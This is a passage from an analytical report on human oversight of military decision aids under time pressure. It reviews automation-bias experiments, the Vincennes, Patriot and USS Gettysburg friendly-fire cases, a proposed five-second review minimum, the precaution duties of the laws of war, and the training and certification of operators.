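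The published scores for single runs fit a version of the formula that squares the timing error, not the formula itself. In that version, an alarm 15 minutes from the ideal loses 36 percent of its score instead of 60. The agents had some idea of when they would fail. If the scores were calculated this way, though, only one of the nine valid alarms named the correct area, while random guessing would have got about three right.

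The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up. It looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and spent 10 percent of the time with too little budget to send an alarm, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alarm module that, like the winner's, warns only when the agent cannot solve the overload.

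Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules. An agent that took no action on the grid gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 month-long runs, and in 21 after they added a forecast of what would happen if another line failed. With the same forecast, a more capable agent improved only from 10 runs to 13. An agent that can fix most problems has to predict which ones it will fail to fix, and an overload alone is a poor predictor of those failures.

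No human operator took part in the competition, and nobody tested whether 35 minutes of warning would have let an operator save the grid. The alarm budget assumes that an operator's attention recovers at a steady 1.5 alarms a day, which is a guess and probably wrong. The competition is better evidence about whether software can ration its alarms than about whether people would trust it.

### When to change the advice on the screen

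A decision aid that sends no false alarms could still overwhelm its operator by revising its advice often. Frequent revisions keep the advice current, apart from any delay in the data queue, but each one may make the operator start again.

The ship's officers show how costly this can be. They have 47 seconds and take a median of 20. Suppose the advice changes once, and anyone who has not yet answered starts again from scratch:

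| Time of revision | Share of late decisions |
|---|---|
| No revision | 4% |
| After 10 seconds | 10% |
| After 20 seconds | 14% |
| After 30 seconds | 13% |
| After 40 seconds | 8% |

The share falls for the latest revisions only because most officers have by then already answered using the old advice. If the advice changed every 10 seconds, 69 percent of decisions would be late. Real officers would remember something from their first assessment, so these figures are close to a worst case.

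One remedy is for the aid to replace its advice only if the new option is clearly better. Among officers still undecided after 20 seconds, 91 percent answer in time if the advice stays the same, but only 73 percent if it changes and they start again. If the old plan has a 70 percent chance of working, the new one needs more than an 88 percent chance to be worth showing. Switching to a plan with a 71 percent chance would make the outcome worse. ACAS X's penalty for reversals similarly limits changes in advice.

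The display can lower that threshold by showing what changed. If the screen marks "interceptor 2 instead of 1, same target" and the officer needs only 5 more seconds (an assumed figure) to take this in, 86 percent of the undecided officers answer in time, and the threshold falls to about a 74 percent chance that the new plan works. However, a change from "hostile" to "possibly civilian" should make the officer start again.

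TCAS can strengthen an advisory immediately, because the pilot only has to do more of the same, but it normally waits at least 5 seconds before reversing one. The airliner version of ACAS X has no such minimum waits and relies instead on penalties in its decision logic. It also reversed advisories less often than TCAS in simulation, so a well-chosen penalty may work better than a fixed wait.

Close to the deadline, the aid should stop updating its advice. With 10 seconds left, about 60 percent of the officers who are still undecided will answer in time if the advice stays the same, but only 8 percent will if an update makes them start again. Keeping an old plan that has a 70 percent chance of working therefore leads to success in 42 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a new plan that is certain to work.

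The freeze must not keep dangerous advice on the screen. If the tracked aircraft identifies itself as friendly with 5 seconds left, the aid should immediately withdraw the recommendation to fire and display "hold fire". The officer can follow this instruction without comparing plans, and doesn't have to recall a missile because none has left the ship.

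## Whether people can judge machine advice under a deadline

An alert that reaches an officer in time can still contain wrong advice, which the officer must then spot before the deadline. People sometimes accept bad advice from a machine (automation bias) and sometimes reject good advice because it comes from software (algorithm aversion). Experiments have produced conflicting results on which error a short deadline encourages.

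### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and the participant had to work out which medicine accounted for the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so a participant who always followed it would average 0.70 per alien.

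The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- No AI: the participant worked alone.
- AI before: a recommendation and a short explanation appeared with the puzzle.
- AI after: the participant answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change the answer.
- Mixed: each puzzle used one of the other three arrangements at random.

In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts. In every other shift, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, although participants could carry on after it reached zero. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant followed. In the "AI before" condition, over-reliance was 51 percent without the clock and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The design probably hid part of the effect, because participants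 who had worked a timed shift kept working quickly when the clock was gone.

In the second experiment, each of 316 participants worked a single 20-minute shift, either with the clock throughout or without it:

| Condition | Score, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
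| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

This time, time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came first. Those participants were also the fastest, and they scored about as well as those in the other AI conditions. At these average speeds, they would earn nearly 22 points in a 20-minute shift, compared with under 17 when the advice came after and 14 with no AI. For someone with a queue of similar cases, early advice is therefore worth the extra over-reliance.

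When a single decision has a hard deadline, making people form their own view before seeing the advice could do more harm than good. Suppose this rule added the same 14 seconds to the decisions of the invented ship's officers. The share of late decisions would rise from 4 to about 16 percent. In the experiment, showing the advice later cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points, but only 40 percent of the advice was bad, so it prevented a bad choice in about 6 percent of cases. On these figures, the rule would cause more late decisions than it would prevent bad choices. The balance would be worse with a more accurate aid, because there would be less bad advice to guard against. The comparison is rough, because it combines results from a puzzle game with invented officers.

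The two experiments gave different results for the mixed condition. In the first, it produced the lowest score of the three AI conditions under time pressure (0.65) and the highest over-reliance (65 percent). In the second, it did about as well as the others. A designer who wants to vary when advice appears should therefore test the arrangement first.

Varying the timing of advice by person looks more promising. Participants who over-relied on advice in the first half of a session mostly did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, seeing the advice later raised this group's accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. The other participants did equally well with early or late advice, and answered faster when it came early. Swaroop and colleagues found this by exploring data they already had, and they did not test an aid that adapted to its user. The participants were also laypeople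 solving puzzles in which all the information was on the screen.

### Doctors, pathologists and faces

Experts are harder to recruit, so studies of them are smaller. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. For half the images they had 10 seconds. The AI cut their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the time limit.

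The AI did less well on the question of whether tumour cells exceeded 25 percent, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. Participants switched sides of that threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. The researchers count the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 percent, which was the same with and without a time limit. This rate looks low partly because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

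In the 38 cases, these mistakes averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the difference could easily be chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with time pressure and 0.48 without.

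Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first decided alone whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer. The system helped most after the shortest viewing, but its wrong answers lowered accuracy at all three durations. On average, people with the system did worse than the system alone. Each participant saw only two wrong answers at each duration, and could not look at the faces again once the advice appeared.

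Trauma doctors were much less suggestible. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 recorded emergencies based on real patients. Participants listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to decide whether the patient needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of them deliberately wrong.

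With both the summary and the recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, and participants took no longer. The summary alone made no clear difference. The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement, though. In the condition with both, answers that participants had settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent with no AI.

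Timing limited the effect of both good and bad recommendations. In about a third of decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. In the 71 cases where they saw a wrong recommendation, they changed to a wrong answer only twice. An aid that waits for complete information may therefore be harmless mainly because its advice comes too late to influence decisions.

Hurried people may tend to stay close to whichever answer they had first, which would partly reconcile these results. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest this explanation for two earlier experiments. In one, people who saw an AI prediction at the start moved further from its errors when they had more time. In the other, people who had already answered were less willing to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had less time. The trauma doctors also had their own answers first. The face study fits less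 well, perhaps because participants had little confidence in a first answer based on two seconds' viewing.

Experience helps people resist wrong machine advice, but even very experienced people can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern for ear infections. On its index, where values above 1 mean the AI misled people, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9.

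### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Military participants have shown less automation bias than critics expected. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow mistaken advice from the machine, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

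The researchers think West Point's training helped but say they cannot prove it. The public had answered an earlier survey, so growing familiarity with AI may account for some of the gap between them and the cadets. The cadets are also students, and they answered a 12-minute questionnaire in a course that gave bonus points for taking part, under conditions very different from a night watch on a cruiser.

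*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study, points further in the same direction. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract of the paper, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), which may describe the same study, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than an aid. Its author complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

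Neither result shows that soldiers judge advice well. Someone who distrusts all software will reject its correct warnings along with its errors, and may too readily believe a human analyst who is wrong. Participants in an experiment also know that no superior is waiting for more targets.

Fatigue may matter as much as attitude. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people looking for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Participants used the software sensibly, but it did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. So an aid that asks operators whether they are sure would be least useful at the end of a long watch.

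### Three minutes and forty seconds on the Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, had far more time than participants in any of these experiments. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

The ship's systems correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The inquiry concluded that the crew may have distorted what they saw because they were under stress and unconsciously trying to make the data fit the attack they expected.

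Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, because the crew rejected a correct output from Aegis. "Rejected" may be too strong, since by the inquiry's account the crew misread and misreported figures, which is different from considering a machine's advice and deciding against it. The captain also relied on what his team told him, so extra time would have helped him only if he or someone else had used it to check the altitude again.

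### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants the law to protect time for review. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that oversight by a person who can only veto "collapses under realistic operational conditions." In the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement it authorises.

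The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and vehicles, when time is not critical. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming munitions, including Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, and the guns that intercept rockets and mortar shells. Commanders could also waive the rule for operational need, or require a longer wait where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

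Viteznik writes that five seconds "is not an arbitrary number." The lower bound comes from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. The drivers could barely grasp the situation in under about three seconds and gained little from having more than seven. An officer's judgement is harder than a driver's, so these studies support the claim that two seconds is too short, but not that five is enough.

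The upper bound has a weaker basis. Viteznik takes it from research on position updates that arrive about ten seconds late, like those on Bryant and Smith's delayed map. That delay made the data old but did not give anyone ten seconds to review a recommendation. If the radar keeps updating the track while the officer thinks, a ten-second review need not make the data old.

Her third piece of evidence is a 2003 case in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet when the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. She concedes that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the shootdown, and if anything it suggests that five seconds is too short. The Patriot system had also classified the jet as an incoming missile, so her exemption would probably have covered this case.

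The experiments give little reason to expect that a five-second wait would help much. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, participants who received early advice under time pressure took an average of 41 seconds and still followed 59 percent of the bad recommendations. In the face study, wrong advice lowered accuracy after ten seconds of viewing as well as after two. Only about three in 1,000 of the invented ship's officers would answer within five seconds anyway. The rule would mainly affect operators who approve almost by reflex, and even they could press the button after one second and let the system wait for the other four.

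The five-second wait could matter more for bulk approvals. If it applied to each target in turn, a list of 50 would take at least four minutes and ten seconds. The proposal does not specify whether the waits may overlap.

Viteznik herself raises the objection that an opponent without a minimum would gain five seconds in every engagement. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. She replies that the exemptions and waivers cover urgent cases, and that US forces already live with delays from slow networks and limited computing power. Her reply works for a planned strike on a building, where a five-second delay makes almost no difference. When two ships detect each other at the same moment, her reply depends entirely on the waiver, and a commander who expects such a fight will probably waive the rule in advance.

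Another objection is that a fixed wait does not force anyone to think. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way a force evaluates its people determine whether they exercise judgement or treat it as "friction to be minimized." Longer deliberation also had mixed results in *Raising the Stakes* (2025). People who deliberated for longer rejected more wrong AI advice, but also more correct advice. When the stakes were higher, longer deliberation tended to go with more reliance on wrong advice.

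Viteznik answers that time is necessary even if it is not sufficient, and that a minimum "can make a fix possible." This is reasonable, but a useful rule would also specify what the operator must do with the time. For example, the aid could ask the operator for the track's altitude or IFF reply before it accepts an approval. On the Vincennes, a prompt for the altitude might have led someone to recheck it and find the correct figure.

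### What the law requires when time is short

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For operations at sea or in the air, the standard is "all reasonable precautions." The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duties to verify and take precautions as customary law, which binds all states.

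A later treaty on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The time available is one of those circumstances. A ship's officer with 47 seconds can check the IFF reply and call the aircraft by radio but cannot send a jet to look at it. A planner with a week can order new satellite images and search public records. Failing to make the same check may therefore be lawful for the officer but unlawful for the planner.

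In its observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC adds that commanders must assess information from all available sources, so relying on one output from a decision aid is unlikely to satisfy the law. It also notes that forces have reduced civilian casualties through "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down. It recommends designing and using aids so that people have enough time to deliberate, but does not specify how many seconds they need.

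The harder legal problem arises when the attacker causes the shortage of time. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as when a nuclear missile lands within 30 minutes of launch, from induced scarcity, as when commanders expect people to approve targets as fast as software can produce them.

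Amoroso and colleagues give Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza as an example of induced scarcity. According to anonymous sources quoted by the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by the number of targets. One reviewer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender. The sources put the system's error rate at around 10 percent. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that such a practice violates the duty to take precautions.

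Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target are probably incorrect, and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If the reports are right, though, the legal argument is strong, because the commanders could have staffed a better check and chose not to. Checking 100 targets for half an hour each takes 50 hours of work, which five people could do in ten-hour shifts. The reported 20-second reviews would also have met the proposed five-second minimum.

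In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) is concerned about the quality of commanders' judgement as well as its speed. Commanders must reason about the particular case to decide whether civilian harm would be excessive, and she argues that decision aids encourage them to replace this reasoning with a casualty estimate and a numerical cut-off. The substitution is tempting under a deadline because two numbers can be compared quickly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) similarly warn that people who rely too heavily on an aid for legal assessments can end up passively approving its output.

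### Whether faster aids leave more time to think

Supporters of these aids expect the opposite effect, because people can spend their time on decisions that need judgement if software sorts the images and drafts the options. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that AI could, "in a perfect world," free users for choices such as ensuring that an attack is lawful. The ICRC reports a related argument that quicker and wider analysis can help commanders comply with the law. Dorsey accepts that aids can sometimes help to protect civilians.

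Whether software that saves preparation time leaves more time for review depends on the workload. Suppose an analyst works eight hours and handles ten targets, spending 40 minutes preparing each file and 8 minutes reviewing it. If software cuts preparation to 5 minutes and the analyst still handles ten targets, each review can last 43 minutes. If commanders raise the quota to 60, each review lasts only 3 minutes, less than before the software arrived. Both sides can therefore be right about the same tool, and a force that wants longer reviews has to limit the number of targets per reviewer.

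Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save time in warning of a nuclear attack, because even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that is not happening. Officers would have to check the warning, and the opacity of machine learning would make that slow. If the AI detects a launch three minutes sooner but its warning takes five minutes to check, leaders lose two minutes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly consider the recommendations of decision aids in general hard to verify independently under time pressure.

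This argument is strongest when officers can check the machine only by working out how it reached its answer. If a separate radar can confirm or rule out the missile, officers can consult it without understanding the software, and the three minutes remain available for the decision. Officers would have to confirm a human analyst's warning too, so only the additional checking time counts against the AI.

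## Training operators to decide in time

A second radar helps only if the officer remembers to check it before the time limit runs out. The officer on the invented ship needs to practise doing this, as well as recognising what kind of track is on the screen, noticing when the aid's advice does not fit the other evidence, and deciding within 47 seconds. The officer also needs to practise deciding from the track's speed, height and IFF reply alone, for when the aid shows "no recommendation".

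Ordinary drills can leave out wrong advice. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations and the simulator copies that rate. A trainee who does 50 drills then has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing a wrong recommendation. For that trainee, checking takes time in every drill and never catches an error, so the trainee learns to accept whatever the aid recommends. The US Army's Patriot crews had learned to do much the same before they went to Iraq in 2003.

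### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery guarding the base misclassified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and shot it down, killing both crew members. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the Patriot shootdowns. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that the operators had less than ten seconds to decide.

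US investigators thought the jet's IFF was probably not working. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), a British inquiry also criticised Patriot's rules for opening fire, its criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and the crews' unrealistic training. The battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. Shukla adds that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and that a deliberate pause might have led to a correct classification.

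The ten-second limit resulted from the misclassification. A real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery within seconds, but a Tornado coming home to land was no threat, and the crew could have taken much longer to identify it. They could not be sure at the time that it was harmless, and waiting would have put the battery at risk if the missile had been real. Training could at least have taught them that this classification was doubtful.

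After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 that its seeker had found, killing the pilot.

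The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is probably right about the launch, since the new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. A single rehearsal might have revealed the problem.

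Hawley's account implies that batteries were also in automatic mode during the Tornado shootdown, but Kahn and colleagues report that some of that year's mistaken shots were fired in semi-automatic mode. The mode probably made little difference for crews who trusted the system this much.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles by US Patriot units in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The units also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their 11 targets were friendly. That share was high even though they fired on only about one friendly flight in 20,000, because friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

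The Patriot crews had prepared for a different mix of tracks from the one they faced. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". According to Hawley, tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached the training courses. The Army's inquiry criticised the reliance on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

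The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's automatic missile defence a substantial success, with eight certain interceptions and one probable. It noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it. Hawley also accepts that a large raid could overwhelm operators who intervene too much. Crews therefore need to learn which classifications to doubt, because doubting all of them would let real missiles through. The Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

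### What the Army changed

Hawley considered the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight to firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. The Army also tested a larger command team at battalion level, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement.

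The first results were poor. Before a 2006 test of new software, the test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software.

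By 2017, Hawley thought much of the work was still undone. Courses were not much longer, most changes were additions to old courses, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had warned against automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in showing the Army should have listened. But the Army's own inquiry and evaluators support much of his criticism. His account is now almost ten years old, and the Army may have fixed some of these problems since.

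### The time the Gettysburg's crew had

The USS Gettysburg crew that shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024 had roughly one or two minutes before the first shot, more than the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. In Shukla's timeline, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 GMT, announced the first engagement at 23:24, and fired again about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

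Other people in the strike group could have corrected the mistake. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The Navy's investigators, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The watchstanders failed to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly about a possible mistake. The investigators noted that the Navy had trained and certified them to do this.

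The displays gave the crew a false picture, and the crew's habits did not help them correct it. Shukla reports an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF failed five times and had to be reset, but nobody reported this up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had just taken over and did not know about the malfunction. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems, according to TWZ.

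Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A useful habit would be to ask at every handover which sensors have failed and how old their data are. A crew can practise this without a simulator.

The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Air Force Times quotes a strike group official who wanted a joint sail "longer than two days" and complained that there had been no chance to learn from mistakes and try something else. On the night itself, the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the mission briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters.

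The strike group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. This saves time, but it means that silence counts as permission. The investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. For that to happen, someone would have had to recognise the first mistake and object within the roughly 40 seconds between launches. Senior officers therefore need timed practice in stopping an engagement.

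The Navy has since begun 15 retraining initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into training. Many of the investigation's conclusions remain secret, and according to Air Force Times, it is uncertain how the Navy will prevent a similar accident.

### Practising with wrong advice

One remedy is to put machine errors into drills. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of following wrong advice but may not remove it. The experiment was small, and thorough checking takes time that a missile crew may not have.

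Instructors have to choose how often the aid should be wrong in drills. If it is wrong in 10 percent of them, a trainee who does 50 will see about five errors. A much higher rate could teach trainees to distrust good advice, as frequent false alarms do. Instructors should therefore tell trainees that the aid is wrong more often in drills than in real operations, but not which drills contain errors.

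Instructors should score how often trainees accept good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice. The aid's errors should vary between drills. In one drill the aid might misclassify an airliner as a missile, and in another it might base its advice on a track that stopped updating 30 seconds earlier. In a third, the aid could fail completely, leaving the officer to decide without it.

### Adding stress gradually

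*Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) reviews research on stress and friendly fire. It recommends teaching a skill in calm conditions and then gradually adding pressure, because high stress tends to make learning harder. Well-practised skills hold up better under stress because they need less attention.

The review also found that people under stress tend to fall back on what they learned first, even if they have since learned something better. This is a problem for the Army's approach of adding lessons to old courses. A Patriot operator who first learns to accept classifications and later learns to question them may, in combat, go back to accepting them. Teaching checking from the first lesson would probably be safer. However, Greitzer and Andrews were proposing a research agenda and did not test such a course.

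Expectations can also cause errors. In one example, a pilot who has heard that only the enemy is north of a river may fire too soon at the first target there. On the Gettysburg, observers believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so any remaining track looked hostile. Some drills should therefore include a friendly aircraft where the briefing said there would be none.

Stress can also make team members concentrate on their own tasks and lose sight of the team's, which may partly explain the lack of backup on the Gettysburg. Crews therefore need to practise together under pressure. Simulators can provide some of that pressure, but Hawley warns that extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most, are the hardest to train for.

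### How long the skill lasts

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 53 studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, the average participant scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower than before the break, which in a normal distribution is a drop from the middle of the group to about the bottom 8 percent. Participants lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed. A watch officer's judgement is a mental task in which accuracy matters, so it may fade relatively fast. But the studies covered many kinds of task, and the average does not predict the loss for any particular crew.

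Cruz and colleagues recommended retraining crews once a year. Whether that is often enough depends on how quickly the crew slows down. Suppose the median response time of the invented ship's officers rises by 5 percent for each month without practice, while the spread stays the same:

| Months since practice | Median response | Late decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 seconds | 4% |
| 3 | 23 seconds | 8% |
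| 6 | 27 seconds | 13% |
| 12 | 36 seconds | 30% |

At this rate, annual training would be too rare, because the officers would fall below a requirement of 95 percent on-time answers within about three weeks. If they slowed by only 1 percent a month, about 7 percent of decisions would be late after a year, which some commanders might accept. A navy should therefore measure the loss of skill by testing crews one, three and six months after training, and set the training interval from the results. The tests should also count wrong answers, because an officer who has lost accuracy may still answer quickly.

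Operators need this practice even if they stand watch every day, because a routine watch may include hundreds of friendly tracks but no missile and no obvious error by the aid. A team also loses skill when members leave, even if those who remain have practised recently. An annual session is best treated as a minimum, with short drills in between and extra training after a major software change.

### Qualifying operators and certifying units

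CSET proposes that armed forces train operators thoroughly in what a decision aid can and cannot do. People involved in lethal operations would also have to pass exams for an official qualification for their role. Units would be certified regularly and would share performance data with analysts and testing experts, who could check whether the aid still worked as intended. A Responsible AI Officer in each unit would pass on new information, report accidents, and record software flaws and user mistakes.

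An examination could draw on *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper behind these proposals, which advises commanders to ask what the aid is meant to do, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how operators interpret its output. An examiner could ask an air-defence officer whether the aid's training data included anti-ship ballistic missiles, and what to do if they did not.

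A qualification may not show whether people will perform under pressure. The Gettysburg's watchstanders were certified in forceful backup but did not use it. The Patriot test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. CSET's plan to collect performance data would help if certifiers recorded response times and errors, not just attendance.

Certifiers would also need to run enough trials. A crew that is late in 10 percent of scenarios has about a 35 percent chance of completing ten without a late decision. To show with 95 percent confidence that a crew is on time in at least 95 percent of scenarios, certifiers would need 59 scenarios with no late decision. At five minutes each, these would take about five hours in a simulator, which seems reasonable for a crew that may have to shoot at aircraft.

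Recent practice in the US armed forces covers only part of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to update its training requirements so that operators, commanders and technical staff know how decision aids fail. They also warn that people who repeatedly defer to an aid may lose the ability to make complex assessments without it. A senior Navy official said that fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if the units have the necessary people, training and equipment. The official also said that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, Breaking Defense reported.

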